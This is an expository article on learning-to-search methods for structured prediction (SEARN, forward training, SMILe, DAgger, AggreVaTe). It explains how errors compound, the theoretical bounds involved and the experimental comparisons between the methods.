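# DAgger, SEARN and learning to search in structured prediction

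## Predicting a structure one decision at a time, and why errors compound

Structured prediction is machine learning for outputs made of interdependent parts. A part-of-speech tagger outputs a tag for every word of a sentence, a parser outputs a tree, and in both cases the right choice in one place depends on the choices elsewhere. Learning to search is a family of methods that train a classifier to build such outputs one small decision at a time. The main algorithms (SEARN, forward training, SMILe, DAgger, AggreVaTe and LOLS) date from 2009 to 2015. They come partly from research on language and partly from imitation learning, in which a robot or a game-playing program learns to copy an expert. In both fields, a system that acts on its own earlier decisions can drift into situations that its training data never covered.

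*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the setting with the sentence "John saw Mary". The correct tags are noun, verb, noun (N V N). A left-to-right tagger commits to a tag for "John", then moves on to "saw" and "Mary". The usual measure of error is the Hamming loss, the number of wrong tags, so N N N has a loss of 1 and N N V a loss of 2.

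Tagging each word separately, without considering the other tags, often works, but it can fail on ambiguous words such as "saw", which can be a verb or a noun. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (Sutton and McCallum, 2010) gives a clearer example from the labelling of names, where "New York" is a location but "New York Times" is an organisation. Neighbouring labels carry information about each other, and a classifier that treats them as independent doesn't use it.

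### Scoring whole outputs

A popular way to account for such dependencies is to score complete outputs. A conditional random field (CRF) assigns a score to every possible tagging of the sentence, converts the scores to probabilities, and predicts the tagging with the highest score. With 40 tags, a ten-word sentence has 40¹⁰ taggings, about 10¹⁶, which is too many to score one by one. If the score only involves neighbouring pairs of tags, dynamic programming (solving the problem for each prefix and reusing the answers) can still find the exact best tagging in roughly 10 × 40² = 16,000 steps.

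The model therefore has to be one that allows efficient search. *Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009), which introduced SEARN, describes cases where exact search is difficult. If the score depends on the previous k tags instead of just one, the work grows exponentially in k. For most word-based and phrase-based translation models, exact search is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time. Some syntax-based translation models do have polynomial algorithms, but with running times like n¹¹, they are too slow to be practical.

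Training has the same problem, because a CRF must sum over all taggings to compute its probabilities, and it must do so repeatedly while fitting its weights. One can use approximate search instead, but then the theory behind the training no longer applies, and weights that suit exact search may work poorly with the approximation.

A greedy sequence of decisions does not search for the best whole output. Tagging ten words takes ten calls to a classifier, and the features can use anything in the input and any earlier decision, such as whether the sentence has had a verb yet. SEARN also allows a freer choice of loss, because it only requires a way to compute the loss of a finished output, whereas a CRF optimises a smooth approximation to getting the entire output right. This matters for the F1 score, the standard measure for finding names in text, which balances missed names against false ones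 and cannot be written as a sum over words. Daumé and colleagues point out that where most words belong to no name, Hamming loss, which counts wrongly tagged words, often favours a system that finds no names at all over one that finds some and gets others wrong.

They also compare the computation their method needs with that of the max-margin Markov network, a relative of the CRF that they considered the most powerful general framework of the time. They prove that whenever the search needed to train that network is feasible, an optimal teacher for learning to search is no harder to compute, and that for some problems the teacher takes constant time while the network's search is NP-hard. The theorem is only about running time, though. A greedy tagger is fast, but it can't take back a tag when later words reveal a mistake. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial outputs,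 and Daumé and colleagues fit it into their scheme by treating the whole queue of partial outputs as a single state.

### The vocabulary, on three words

A *state* is the input plus the decisions made so far. When the tagger reaches "saw", the state is the sentence with "John" tagged N and the other two words untagged, written [N _ _]. A *policy* is a rule that picks the next decision from the current state. The learned policy is a classifier that takes features of the state, such as the current word and the previous tag, and outputs a tag.

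The *reference policy* is the teacher, which Daumé and colleagues call the initial policy and the imitation learning papers call the expert. In tagging, it is available only during training because it uses the correct tags. Under Hamming loss it is trivial to compute, since it picks V for "saw" whatever tag the tagger gave "John". In general, an optimal reference policy picks the decision that leads to the lowest final loss if all later decisions are also optimal. That decision can be hard to work out after a mistake, and Chang and colleagues cite work on parsing as an example.

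To make a training example, an algorithm needs a state and some judgement of the decisions available there. *Roll-in* is the sequence of decisions that leads to that state. If the reference policy makes these decisions, the state at "saw" is always [N _ _], but if the learned policy makes them and tags "John" as a verb, the state is [V _ _]. *Roll-out* completes the output after a trial decision. For example, the algorithm tries N at "saw", lets some policy tag "Mary", and counts the wrong tags.

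The *cost-to-go* is the expected loss from a state onward, given a first decision and the policy followed after it. At [N _ _], with the reference policy doing the roll-out, tagging "saw" as V has a cost-to-go of 0 and tagging it as N has a cost-to-go of 1, because the policy tags "Mary" correctly either way. The same wrong tag leads to a higher loss when a weaker policy finishes the sentence. For example, a half-trained policy might supply a verb late in the sentence if none has appeared. After N N it tags "Mary" as a verb, which raises the cost-to-go of N to 2.

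These numbers can be used directly for training. In *cost-sensitive classification*, each possible label has its own cost, whereas ordinary classification only distinguishes right from wrong. With the half-trained policy, the costs at "saw" might be 0 for V, 2 for N and 1 for determiner, if the policy then tags "Mary" correctly after a determiner. Training on these costs pushes the classifier toward the lower-cost mistake. The algorithms differ largely in which policy they use for the roll-in and which for the roll-out, a scheme that *Non-Monotonic Sequential Text Generation* (2019) sets out compactly.

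Turning a sentence into three classification examples is a *reduction*, which converts one kind of learning problem into another for which good solvers exist. A reduction is worth having if it comes with a guarantee. The blog post *Lower Bounds for Learning Reductions* gives the general form of this guarantee, which is that regret r on the subproblems implies regret at most f(r) on the original problem. Regret is the loss in excess of some benchmark, such as the best available policy. In tagging, the guarantee should limit how many wrong tags per sentence we can expect from a classifier with error rate ε per tag.

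One more term belongs to online learning, where examples arrive in a stream and the learner updates as it goes. Suppose a tagger works through 10,000 sentences and revises its policy after each. Afterwards one can look for the single fixed policy that would have done best on those same 10,000 sentences. The tagger is a *no-regret learner* if the gap between its average loss and that policy's average loss shrinks to zero as the stream gets longer:

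(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) − min over π of (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π) → 0

Here πᵢ is the policy in round i and ℓᵢ is the loss in that round. The definition doesn't require the examples to come from one fixed distribution. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) stress in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the losses may even change adversarially. This is useful here because changing a tagger's policy also changes the states it will meet.

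### Training on correct histories

The simplest training scheme uses the reference policy for roll-in. Each sentence in a correctly tagged corpus becomes a series of decisions, and the classifier learns to predict each tag from the words and the correct previous tags. Maximum entropy Markov models, an older type of tagger, are trained this way, and in imitation learning the scheme is called behaviour cloning. It needs only one round of training and no roll-outs.

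At test time the tagger has only its own previous tags, which may be wrong. Suppose it mistags "saw" as a noun and reaches "Mary" in the state [N N _]. Training on this sentence never produced that state, so anything the classifier has learned about two nouns in a row comes from sentences that really contained them. The classifier also had no reason to learn how much to discount the previous tag, because that tag was right in every training example. Chang and colleagues call the states from this kind of roll-in "unrealistically good".

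Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a number on the damage. Write J(π) for the expected total cost of running policy π for T decisions, where each decision costs between 0 and 1. For tagging with Hamming loss, J(π) is the expected number of wrong tags. Let π* be the reference policy, and let ε be the average rate at which π disagrees with π* on the states that π* reaches. Then

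J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Over T decisions, the chance that π departs from the reference policy's path at all is at most Tε. In the worst case, every step from the first departure on has a cost of 1, for a total of at most T. Multiplying the two bounds gives T²ε.

This bound is tight. Ross and Bagnell constructed a problem where the learned policy's cost is (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε. One can read this as a policy that goes wrong with probability εT, incurring the maximum cost T, and otherwise matches its teacher. If the teacher makes no errors, the cost equals the bound exactly. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount a later result that the right loss function removes the explicit dependence on length when the teacher is noise-free and the learner's policy class contains it.

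### Kääriäinen's chain

Matti Kääriäinen gave an example in 2006 that is closer to tagging, and both Daumé and colleagues and Ross and colleagues reproduce his formula. The formula is easiest to derive for a sequence with two possible labels, where each correct label is the same as the one before and the input contains no other clue. The classifier copies the previous label, but with probability ε it outputs the other label. When it is tested on correct histories, its error rate is ε.

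Now run it on its own output, starting from a correct label. Position t is wrong if the previous label was wrong and the classifier copied it faithfully, or if the previous label was right and the classifier slipped. With pₜ for the probability that position t is wrong,

pₜ = pₜ₋₁(1 − ε) + (1 − pₜ₋₁)ε

and with p₀ = 0 this solves to

pₜ = (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵗ) / 2

A second slip makes the labels correct again, so pₜ levels off at one half and never reaches 1. With ε = 0.01, the tenth label is wrong about 9% of the time, the fiftieth 32% and the hundredth 43%. Over all hundred positions, this gives about 29 expected mistakes, compared with 1 if errors did not spread.

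| Error rate ε | Length T | Mistakes if errors did not spread (Tε) | Mistakes in the chain | Bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 29 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 475 | 10,000 |

The top rows show the quadratic growth. While Tε is small, pₜ is close to tε, and the sum is close to T²ε/2, half the bound. In the lower rows, the bound stops being informative, because a sequence of 100 labels can't contain more than 100 mistakes, and one of 1,000 can't contain 10,000.

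The SEARN paper gives the sum and says it is about T/2 "for small ε or large T". This is right for large T, and the last row is already near 500, but it is wrong for small ε. With T at 100 and ε at 0.0001, the chain makes half a mistake on average, not 50. Ross and colleagues correctly describe the growth for small ε in a footnote as proportional to T²ε.

Errors usually compound much less in real tagging than in this chain. The word "Mary" is strong evidence for a noun whatever came before it, so a wrong tag on "saw" has a fair chance of causing no further errors. The chain is the extreme case because its classifier has only the history to predict from.

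### Training on the learner's own states

All the algorithms address this problem by training on the states that the learner itself reaches. If the tagger tends to mistake "saw" for a noun, the training data will include [N N _] with the reference policy's answer for "Mary", which is still N. The classifier is then trained on what to do after that mistake, and it can learn to rely more on the word and less on a previous tag that may be wrong.

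If a tagger errs at an average rate of ε on the states it reaches by itself, its expected number of wrong tags is Tε, with no T² factor, because those are the states in which it tags. ε can still be large. In the copying chain, retraining can't lower the classifier's error rate, because nothing in the state reveals that an earlier label was wrong. But the error rate measured on the classifier's own states would be 29% instead of a misleading 1%, and when the input does contain another clue, the classifier now has examples from which it can learn to use it.

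The remedy is circular because the states depend on the policy, the policy depends on the training data, and the training data should come from those states. Ross and colleagues note that this makes the optimisation non-convex even when the loss in each state is convex, so one can't solve for the right policy in a single step as one can in ordinary supervised learning. In imitation learning, one also has to run a policy to find out which states it reaches. The algorithms therefore alternate between running a policy and training on the states it reached.

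## Moving from the reference policy to a learned one with SEARN, forward training and SMILe

One way to break this circularity is to start with the reference policy, which already reaches good states, and gradually replace its decisions with those of classifiers. SEARN and SMILe replace a small random share of all decisions in each round. Forward training replaces the decisions at one position in the sequence at a time, which is less practical but makes the mathematics easier to follow.

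### One round of SEARN

SEARN keeps a current policy h, which at the start is simply the reference policy. With "John saw Mary" as a training sentence, a round goes like this:

1. Run h on the sentence. This gives three states, one before each word.
2. In each state, try every possible tag. After each trial tag, let h finish the sentence, and compute the loss of the result.
3. Subtract the lowest of these losses from all of them. What remains is the cost of each tag.
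4. Do the same for every other training sentence, and train a cost-sensitive classifier h′ on all the examples.
5. Replace h with a mixture that uses h′ with probability α and the old h otherwise.

The subtraction in step 3 keeps earlier mistakes from adding to a tag's recorded cost. Suppose h has mistagged "John" as a verb. Every completion then contains at least one wrong tag, and the final losses at "saw" might be 1 for V, 2 for N and 2 for determiner. The recorded costs are 0, 1 and 1.

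The mixture in step 5 draws a new random number for every decision, so h′ may tag "saw" while the old policy tags the words on either side. After n rounds the reference policy still has a weight of (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.1, it makes 12% of the decisions after 20 rounds. Because the reference policy is available only during training, SEARN stops when that policy's weight is small, deletes it and rescales the remaining weights to sum to one. The final policy in this example is a random mixture of 20 classifiers. It requires storing all of them and may tag the same sentence differently on two runs.

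### Three ways to estimate the costs

Step 2 is the expensive one. A ten-word sentence with 40 tags needs 400 completions per round, which together take 1,800 further decisions. The current policy is also random, so one completion gives only a noisy estimate of the expected loss. Daumé and colleagues describe three options:

- Complete the output many times after each trial decision and average the losses. They consider this probably the best choice for quality.
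- Complete it once, using the same random numbers for every trial decision, so that luck affects the alternatives as equally as possible.
- Let the reference policy do the roll-out instead of h. For many losses one can then work out the result without running anything.

Under Hamming loss, the last option eliminates roll-outs. The cost is always 0 for the correct tag and 1 for any other, so the cost-sensitive problem becomes ordinary classification. However, the costs no longer reflect the mistakes that the learned part of h would make later.

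In earlier experiments for Daumé's 2006 thesis, the shortcut did about as well as the alternatives on easy problems (those where a low loss is achievable). It also usually beat the single completion, which Daumé and colleagues attributed to noise. The shortcut's performance on easy problems is reasonable, since a good learned policy finishes most outputs much as the reference policy would. The result is less reassuring for hard problems, where the two policies differ most.

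### What the theorem guarantees

Write L(h) for the expected loss of a policy h, c_max for the largest possible loss of a complete output, and ℓ_avg for the average cost that the new classifiers incur, each on the examples from its own round. With α = 1/T³ and 2T³ ln T rounds, the final policy satisfies

L(h_last) ≤ L(π*) + 2T · ℓ_avg · ln T + (1 + ln T) · c_max / T

The proof looks at a single round and counts how often the mixture calls the new classifier h′ while it builds one output.

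If it never calls h′, the output is what the old policy would have produced, and nothing changes. If it calls h′ exactly once, the old policy led to that state and the old policy finishes the output. This is exactly the situation in which SEARN measured the costs, so the extra loss is at most the recorded cost of the decision. Each of the T positions has a chance of at most α of being that one call, which adds at most αTℓ, where ℓ is the average cost of h′. If the mixture calls h′ twice or more, the measured costs are no guide, because the second call may come in a state that only the first call could have led to. The proof then assumes the worst, a loss of c_max. There are fewer than T²/2 pairs of positions, and the chance that h′ decides at both positions of a pair is α². Together,

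L(h_new) ≤ L(h) + αTℓ + ½α²T²c_max

Small steps help because the αTℓ term shrinks in proportion to α, while the other term shrinks in proportion to α². Over 2T³ ln T rounds with α = 1/T³, the αTℓ terms add up to 2T · ℓ_avg · ln T, and the others to c_max · ln T / T. After those rounds, the weight of the reference policy is about e^(−2 ln T), or 1/T². The chance that the reference policy makes any of the T decisions is therefore at most 1/T, so deleting it adds at most c_max / T.

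The growth is close to linear. For T = 100, the factor 2T ln T is 921, whereas the T² factor for training on correct histories is 10,000. But these settings are impractical, because a ten-word sentence would need about 4,600 rounds, each with its own classifier. The last term isn't negligible either. If the loss is the number of wrong tags, c_max equals T and the term is 1 + ln T, so the bound allows 3.3 wrong tags in a ten-word sentence even if every classifier is perfect. The theorem is more useful as evidence that errors needn't grow quadratically than as a prediction of how many there will be.

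### Results on sequences and summaries

Daumé and colleagues tested SEARN on handwriting recognition, finding names in Spanish text, and splitting sentences into phrases, the last both alone and jointly with part-of-speech tagging. The same classifier did better inside SEARN than when it labelled each position independently, and SEARN's results were roughly as good as those of CRFs and related models. They describe these results as state-of-the-art performance from simple applications of the method.

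Their summarization experiment is a harder test of SEARN's claim to generality. The system had to produce a short summary of several documents by selecting sentences and trimming them, and the loss depended on the overlap with summaries written by people. No simple rule gives the best next decision, so they approximated the reference policy by search. SEARN's summaries scored higher when it could trim sentences than when it had to take them whole. A CRF has no obvious way to handle either the decisions or the loss in this task, so the experiment is stronger evidence of SEARN's flexibility than of its accuracy.

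### The debt to conservative policy iteration

SEARN's small steps come from reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. A standard method there, policy iteration, repeatedly estimates how good each action is under the current policy, then switches to the policy that always takes the action with the highest estimate. This works when the estimates are exact, but a switch can make the policy worse when they are approximate. If the estimated values are off by at most δ and rewards one step later count γ times as much, performance can drop by up to 2γδ/(1 − γ), or 198δ when γ = 0.99.

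Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a cautious switch instead, which they called conservative policy iteration:

π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′

Let A be the average advantage of π′, that is, how much better its actions are than those of π on the states that π reaches. Let m be the largest average gain or loss from following π′ for one action in any single state. They proved that

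gain in performance ≥ α/(1 − γ) · (A − 2αγm / (1 − γ(1 − α)))

This has the same form as SEARN's bound for one round, with a benefit proportional to α and a penalty that grows like α² when α is small. If R is the largest reward and A is positive, choosing α = (1 − γ)A/4R guarantees a gain of at least A²/8R. The new policy only has to be better on average, not in every state.

Conservative policy iteration, though, starts from a mediocre policy and improves it, while SEARN starts from what is usually the best policy available and limits how much performance it loses in each round. Kakade and Langford also had to assume that the learner can restart from states drawn from a well-chosen distribution, since otherwise it may never see the states that matter. SEARN gets useful states from its reference policy. John Langford, who worked on both algorithms, traces the steps between them in *Reinforcement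 Learning Reductions Analysis*. He credits SEARN with a better running time than his 2005 method with Bianca Zadrozny, which also needed an optimal policy during training.

According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), the older algorithm still lacks a version that keeps its step-by-step guarantee when a fitted function approximates the values. SEARN does not need such a function because it can finish tagging the sentence and count the wrong tags.

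### Forward training

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls SEARN seminal for showing that structured prediction reduces to a kind of imitation learning. Ross and Bagnell worked on imitation learning itself, where the reference policy may be a person. A person can say what to do in a given state but can hardly supply the cost of every alternative, so both of their 2010 algorithms, forward training and SMILe, use only the reference policy's preferred action.

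Forward training learns a separate policy for each time step. In tagging, π₁ learns to tag the first word. Then π₁ runs on all the training sentences, and π₂ learns to predict the reference policy's tag for the second word from the resulting states. If π₁ mistags "John" as a verb in some sentences, π₂ trains on those states too, in the same proportion as they will occur at test time. Next, π₁ and π₂ produce the training states for π₃, and so on up to π_T.

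Forward training removes the circular dependence between a policy and the states it is trained on, because the states at step t depend only on the policies for earlier steps, which are already fixed. Each policy is trained on the same distribution of states that it will be used on, so its average error in training equals its average error in use, apart from the usual gap between training data and new data.

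To see what this is worth, let ε be the average rate at which the learned policy π disagrees with the reference policy π* on the states that π itself reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong decision can add to the cost-to-go when the reference policy takes over afterwards. The claim is that

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Ross and colleagues prove it with a chain of hybrid policies. Let π₁:ₜ follow the learned policy for the first t decisions and the reference policy for the rest. With t = 0 this is the reference policy, and with t = T it is the learned one. The difference between the two ends is the sum of the differences between neighbours, because everything in between cancels:

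J(π) − J(π*) = Σₜ [J(π₁:ₜ) − J(π₁:ₜ₋₁)], for t from 1 to T

Neighbouring hybrids differ only in the decision at step t. Both follow the learned policy before step t, so they reach the same states with the same probabilities, and both follow the reference policy after it. The difference between them is zero if the two policies agree at step t and at most u if they disagree. If εₜ is the probability that they disagree at step t, each term is at most uεₜ, and the sum over all T steps is at most uTε.

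*Global overview of Imitation Learning* (Attia and Dayan, 2018) states this theorem with ε measured on the reference policy's states, but that version is false. In Kääriäinen's copying chain, ε measured that way is 1% and u is 1, so the bound would be one expected mistake in a sequence of 100 labels, but the expected number is about 29.

The smaller u is, the more the bound helps. Under Hamming loss u is 1, since the reference policy makes no further mistakes. It is also small if the reference policy can recover within a few steps, as when a driver steers a car back to the middle of the road. Ross and colleagues show that if the influence of the starting state decays exponentially at rate δ, u is of order 1/(1 − e^(−δ)), however long the task. If a mistake can't be undone, as when the car falls into a ravine, u can be as large as T. The bound for forward training is then T²ε again, no better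 than the one for training on correct histories.

Forward training is hard to use in practice because it needs a separate policy for each of the T steps. A tagger for sentences of up to 50 words would need 50 classifiers, and the one for position 37 would have to learn to recognize nouns only from the words in that position. Training can't stop early either, because after 20 rounds there is still no learned policy for word 21. For a robot that runs indefinitely, T isn't defined. But the proof doesn't require the policies to differ from step to step. Ross and colleagues state the result for any policy with error rate ε on the states it visits, so a single policy with that error rate gets the same guarantee.

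### SMILe

SMILe (stochastic mixing iterative learning) goes back to a mixture, as in SEARN, so it works when T is large or unknown. It begins with π₀, the reference policy. In round n it runs the current mixture πₙ₋₁, asks the reference policy for the right action in every state along the way, and trains a classifier π̂ₙ to predict those actions. The update is

πₙ = πₙ₋₁ + α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹(π̂ₙ − π₀)

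At round n, SMILe gives the new classifier a weight of α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, all of it taken from the reference policy, whose weight falls to (1 − α)ⁿ. As in SEARN, training can stop after any round, and the reference policy is then removed and the remaining weights rescaled to sum to one.

SMILe needs only one expert action per state, so it avoids the roll-outs that SEARN uses to estimate the cost of each possible action. In a racing game, SEARN would require putting the car back in the same spot for every possible steering angle and driving on each time to see what happens.

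SMILe's update is close to SEARN's. It is algebraically the same as mixing in, with weight α, a copy of the current mixture in which π̂ₙ replaces the reference policy. This copy differs from πₙ₋₁ only in the decisions that the reference policy used to make, so the analysis that Attia and Dayan reproduce can also bound the damage from two calls to the new policy, and needs a worst-case assumption only for three or more. The worst-case term then shrinks with α³, and α can be of order 1/T² instead of 1/T³, with about T² log T rounds. With constants like those in SEARN's theorem, a ten-word sentence takes about 460 rounds instead of 4,600, which is still far too many for most purposes.

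The resulting guarantee is near-linear in T and ε for some classes of problems, including all those where the classification loss is at least as large as the task's own cost. Its error term is an average of the classifiers' error rates, each measured on the states visited by the mixture that produced that classifier's training data. The average uses the final mixture's weights, so an error in an early classifier raises the average more than the same error in a late one.

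Ross and Bagnell tested their approach on two video games, using screen images as input. In the 3D racing game Super Tux Kart the teacher was a human player, and in Mario Bros. it was a near-optimal planning program. They report better performance than ordinary supervised training in both. *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a draft textbook, illustrates the problem with supervised training using a version of the racing task, in which a controller trained by linear regression on a simplified screen image soon drives off the road.

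A blogger who reviewed *Efficient reductions for imitation* (2010) doubted that a teacher would often be available to answer questions during training, and wondered whether one could do just as well by disturbing the states at random, asking the teacher about those, and training once. Availability is a real problem with human teachers, though the racing experiment did use one. It hardly arises in tagging, where the training data contains the correct tags. Random disturbances would require only one round of training, but they would help only if they resembled the learner's own mistakes, which aren't known until the learner runs.

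### Which classifiers end up in charge

SEARN and SMILe take weight from the reference policy at the same rate, but they distribute it very differently. In SEARN, every round shrinks all the existing weights by a factor of 1 − α, so after n rounds the classifier from round j has a weight of α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ, and the newest classifier has the most. In SMILe, a classifier keeps the weight it started with, α(1 − α)ʲ⁻¹, and the oldest has the most. For α = 0.1 and 20 rounds, the shares after removing the reference policy are:

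| Classifier from round | Share in SEARN | Share in SMILe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| 15 | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 11.4% | 1.5% |

SMILe's first six classifiers make more than half of all decisions. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* describes this as sensible because the early classifiers are trained mostly on the teacher's own states and so probably stay closest to the teacher.

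That argument is weak because closeness on the teacher's states does not carry over to the learner's. The classifier from round 1 trains only on the reference policy's states, so it is an ordinary behaviour-cloning policy. SMILe gives it the largest share of the mixture, and further training barely reduces that share. After 50 rounds it is still about 10%, while the classifier from round 50 has less than 0.1%. SEARN's newest classifiers train mostly on states from learned policies, which are closer to the states the final mixture will encounter.

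However, neither scheme removes weak policies from its mixture. Ross and colleagues point out that some policies are worse than others and that the resulting controller may be unstable. In a car, a classifier with a 1.5% share of the mixture would still steer about once in every 65 decisions.

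## DAgger, which pools training data instead of mixing policies

A mixture keeps its early classifiers in use even after training has produced better ones. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, keeps the training examples from every round instead, and ends with a single policy. Ross and colleagues introduced it in 2011. In its simplest form, a tagger learns as follows:

1. Run the reference policy on the training sentences, record the tag it picks in each state, and train a classifier on these examples.
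2. Run the latest classifier on the sentences. In every state it reaches, record the tag that the reference policy would pick there.
3. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones and train a new classifier on the whole collection.
4. After a fixed number of rounds of steps 2 and 3, return the classifier that does best on held-out sentences.

If the first classifier tags "saw" as a noun, DAgger adds the state [N N _] to its training data. The state stays there even if the next classifier tags "saw" correctly, so later classifiers still learn how to continue after that mistake. SEARN trains each new classifier only on the current round's states, and what it learned from earlier states remains only in the old classifiers.

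When collecting data in round i, the general version uses the reference policy for each decision with probability βᵢ. This is useful in early rounds, when a poor classifier would otherwise visit states that a better one never reaches. The simple version sets β₁ to 1 and every later βᵢ to 0.

### Why pooling works

DAgger can be read as online learning. In each round the learner chooses a policy, and the states that policy reaches determine the round's loss function. Training on the pooled examples then selects the policy with the lowest total loss over all rounds so far, a strategy known in online learning as follow-the-leader.

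Following the leader can go badly. Suppose there are two policies, A and B. B starts with 0.5 more total loss than A, and each round adds a loss of 1 to the current leader and 0 to the other policy. The lead changes every round, so following the leader incurs a loss of 1 per round, while staying with either policy would average about 0.5.

A strongly convex loss rules this out. It curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction, so one more round of data can shift its minimum only slightly. After 20 equal rounds, the newest is a twentieth of the data. Follow-the-leader is then a no-regret learner, and its average regret γ_N after N rounds shrinks like 1/N, ignoring log factors.

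Let ε_N be the average loss of the best fixed policy in hindsight, measured on the states from all N rounds. By the definition of regret, DAgger's policies have an average loss of at most ε_N + γ_N, each on the states of its own round. At least one of them must do as well as the average. Putting that policy's loss into the uTε bound from forward training gives an extra cost of at most uT(ε_N + γ_N), and about uT rounds, again ignoring log factors, make the uTγ_N part a constant:

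J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

This requires a training loss that is never smaller than the 0-1 loss for disagreeing with the reference policy. If the reference policy helps collect data, the average of the βᵢ must also go to zero, because even one reference decision can lead to states that the classifier would not reach alone.

The guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence, which may not be the last, so DAgger uses a validation step to choose one. The guarantee doesn't ensure that ε_N is small, so the bound is weak if no single policy does well on the pooled states, including those that the poor early policies reached.

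Ross and colleagues concede that DAgger needs a stronger assumption than SEARN or SMILe. It requires a no-regret learner or a strongly convex loss, whereas the reductions in SEARN and SMILe require only a classifier. The number of wrong tags isn't convex, so people commonly train on a convex substitute, such as the regularized loss of a support vector machine (SVM). ε_N then measures the substitute loss, which can be much larger than the error rate.

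### How many rounds

The handwriting data that both Daumé's and Ross's groups used has words of eight letters on average. For T = 8 and u = 1, the theory suggests the following numbers of rounds:

| Algorithm | Growth of the number of rounds | Rounds for eight letters |
|---|---|---|
| SEARN | 2T³ ln T | about 2,130 |
| SMILe | T² log T | order of 130 |
| DAgger | uT, ignoring log factors | order of 10 |

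The constants for SMILe and DAgger are unknown, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful. DAgger's figure also assumes unlimited data in every round. With only a few sequences per round, the number of rounds the theorem requires grows with u²T².

SEARN's figure is also a worst case. Daumé and colleagues call their theoretical settings pessimistic because a new classifier usually agrees with the policy it is mixed into. They chose α for each round by trying values on development data. The 2011 experiments ran every iterative method for 20 rounds, which is about the number the theory suggests for DAgger on short words but less than a hundredth of the number it suggests for SEARN.

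### The same examples, combined differently

Under Hamming loss, SEARN and DAgger can build identical training examples. When SEARN uses the shortcut of rolling out with the reference policy, it assigns a cost of 0 to the right tag and 1 to every other tag, regardless of earlier mistakes. This is equivalent to an ordinary example labelled with the right tag, which is what DAgger records.

The remaining difference between the two methods is how they combine rounds. At α = 1, SEARN discards the old policy and keeps only the newest classifier, so it differs from the simple version of DAgger only in dropping the earlier examples. The 2011 experiments used SEARN with this cost shortcut, so they are a fairly clean comparison of pooling and mixing, but they don't test SEARN with full roll-outs.

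### Two games and a handwriting task

Ross and colleagues compared methods in the racing game Super Tux Kart by counting how often the kart fell off a track that floats in space. A linear controller steered five times a second from a shrunken image of the screen, and each round of training added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples. A controller trained only on the human player's laps did not improve with more data, because those laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries from mistakes. The controller trained with SMILe, with α = 0.1, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. The one trained with DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. Ross and colleagues did not run SEARN on this task.

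The DAgger paper compared the methods on Super Mario Bros., scoring each by the average distance travelled in stages about 4,250 units long. DAgger reached 3,030 with βᵢ = 0.5^(i−1), and 2,980 when it used the reference policy only in the first round. Both scores beat those of SMILe and of SEARN at each of ten values of α. SEARN did best at α = 0.4 and was unstable at α = 1, so the earlier examples clearly mattered in this task.

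In the Mario game, the planning program that served as teacher always jumped well before an obstacle. A controller cloned from its runs would get stuck against obstacles because its training data didn't show how to get free. DAgger's early controllers got stuck too, but the teacher's answers in those states taught later ones to escape. Ross and colleagues suggest that 0.5^(i−1) did slightly better because the teacher occasionally freed Mario, which produced more varied data. The gap of 50 units is too small to say much about the best schedule.

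The handwriting task is the only one of the three with a structured output. An SVM predicted the letters of each word from left to right, using the image of the current letter and its prediction for the previous one.

| Training method | Letters correct |
|---|---|
| Each letter separately | 82% |
| Correct previous letter | 83.6% |
| DAgger | 85.5% |

More than half of the gain over predicting each letter separately came from training on the learner's own predictions. But SEARN did about as well as DAgger at both α = 0.8 and α = 1. Ross and colleagues explain that the policy influences only a small part of the input here. The input has 128 features from the image, which earlier mistakes can't change, and only 26 from the previous letter. With so little feedback, forgetting old examples does no harm.

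SEARN and SMILe were significantly worse than DAgger at α = 0.1, but this is only weak evidence against mixing in general, because 20 rounds is very few for such a small step. So on the one structured prediction task, DAgger's main advantage over SEARN was that it had no α to tune.

### AggreVaTe brings back the costs

DAgger treats all disagreements with the reference policy alike. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of driving near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert always goes straight, which is very easy to imitate. A learner that only counts disagreements may therefore lower its loss by driving off the cliff.

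Their algorithm, AggreVaTe (aggregate values to imitate), replaces the reference policy's action with its cost-to-go. For each run, it picks a random time t, follows the current policy until then, tries one action, and lets the reference policy finish. The total cost from time t onward becomes one training example. As in DAgger, the examples from all rounds go into one collection, on which the algorithm trains a cost-sensitive classifier. The guarantee is

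J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + T(ε_class + ε_regret) + a term that shrinks like 1/N

Here ε_regret is the online learner's average regret, and ε_class is the lowest average excess cost, relative to the best action in each state, that any available policy achieves on the pooled states. The factor u is gone because the costs now measure how serious each mistake is. Choosing a different action from the expert's adds no cost if the two are equally good. Suppose a driver disagrees with the expert in 1% of decisions, and a disagreement costs 0.1 on average but 100 at worst. DAgger's bound allows an extra cost of 100 × 0.01 = 1 per decision, whereas the corresponding term in AggreVaTe's bound is 0.001.

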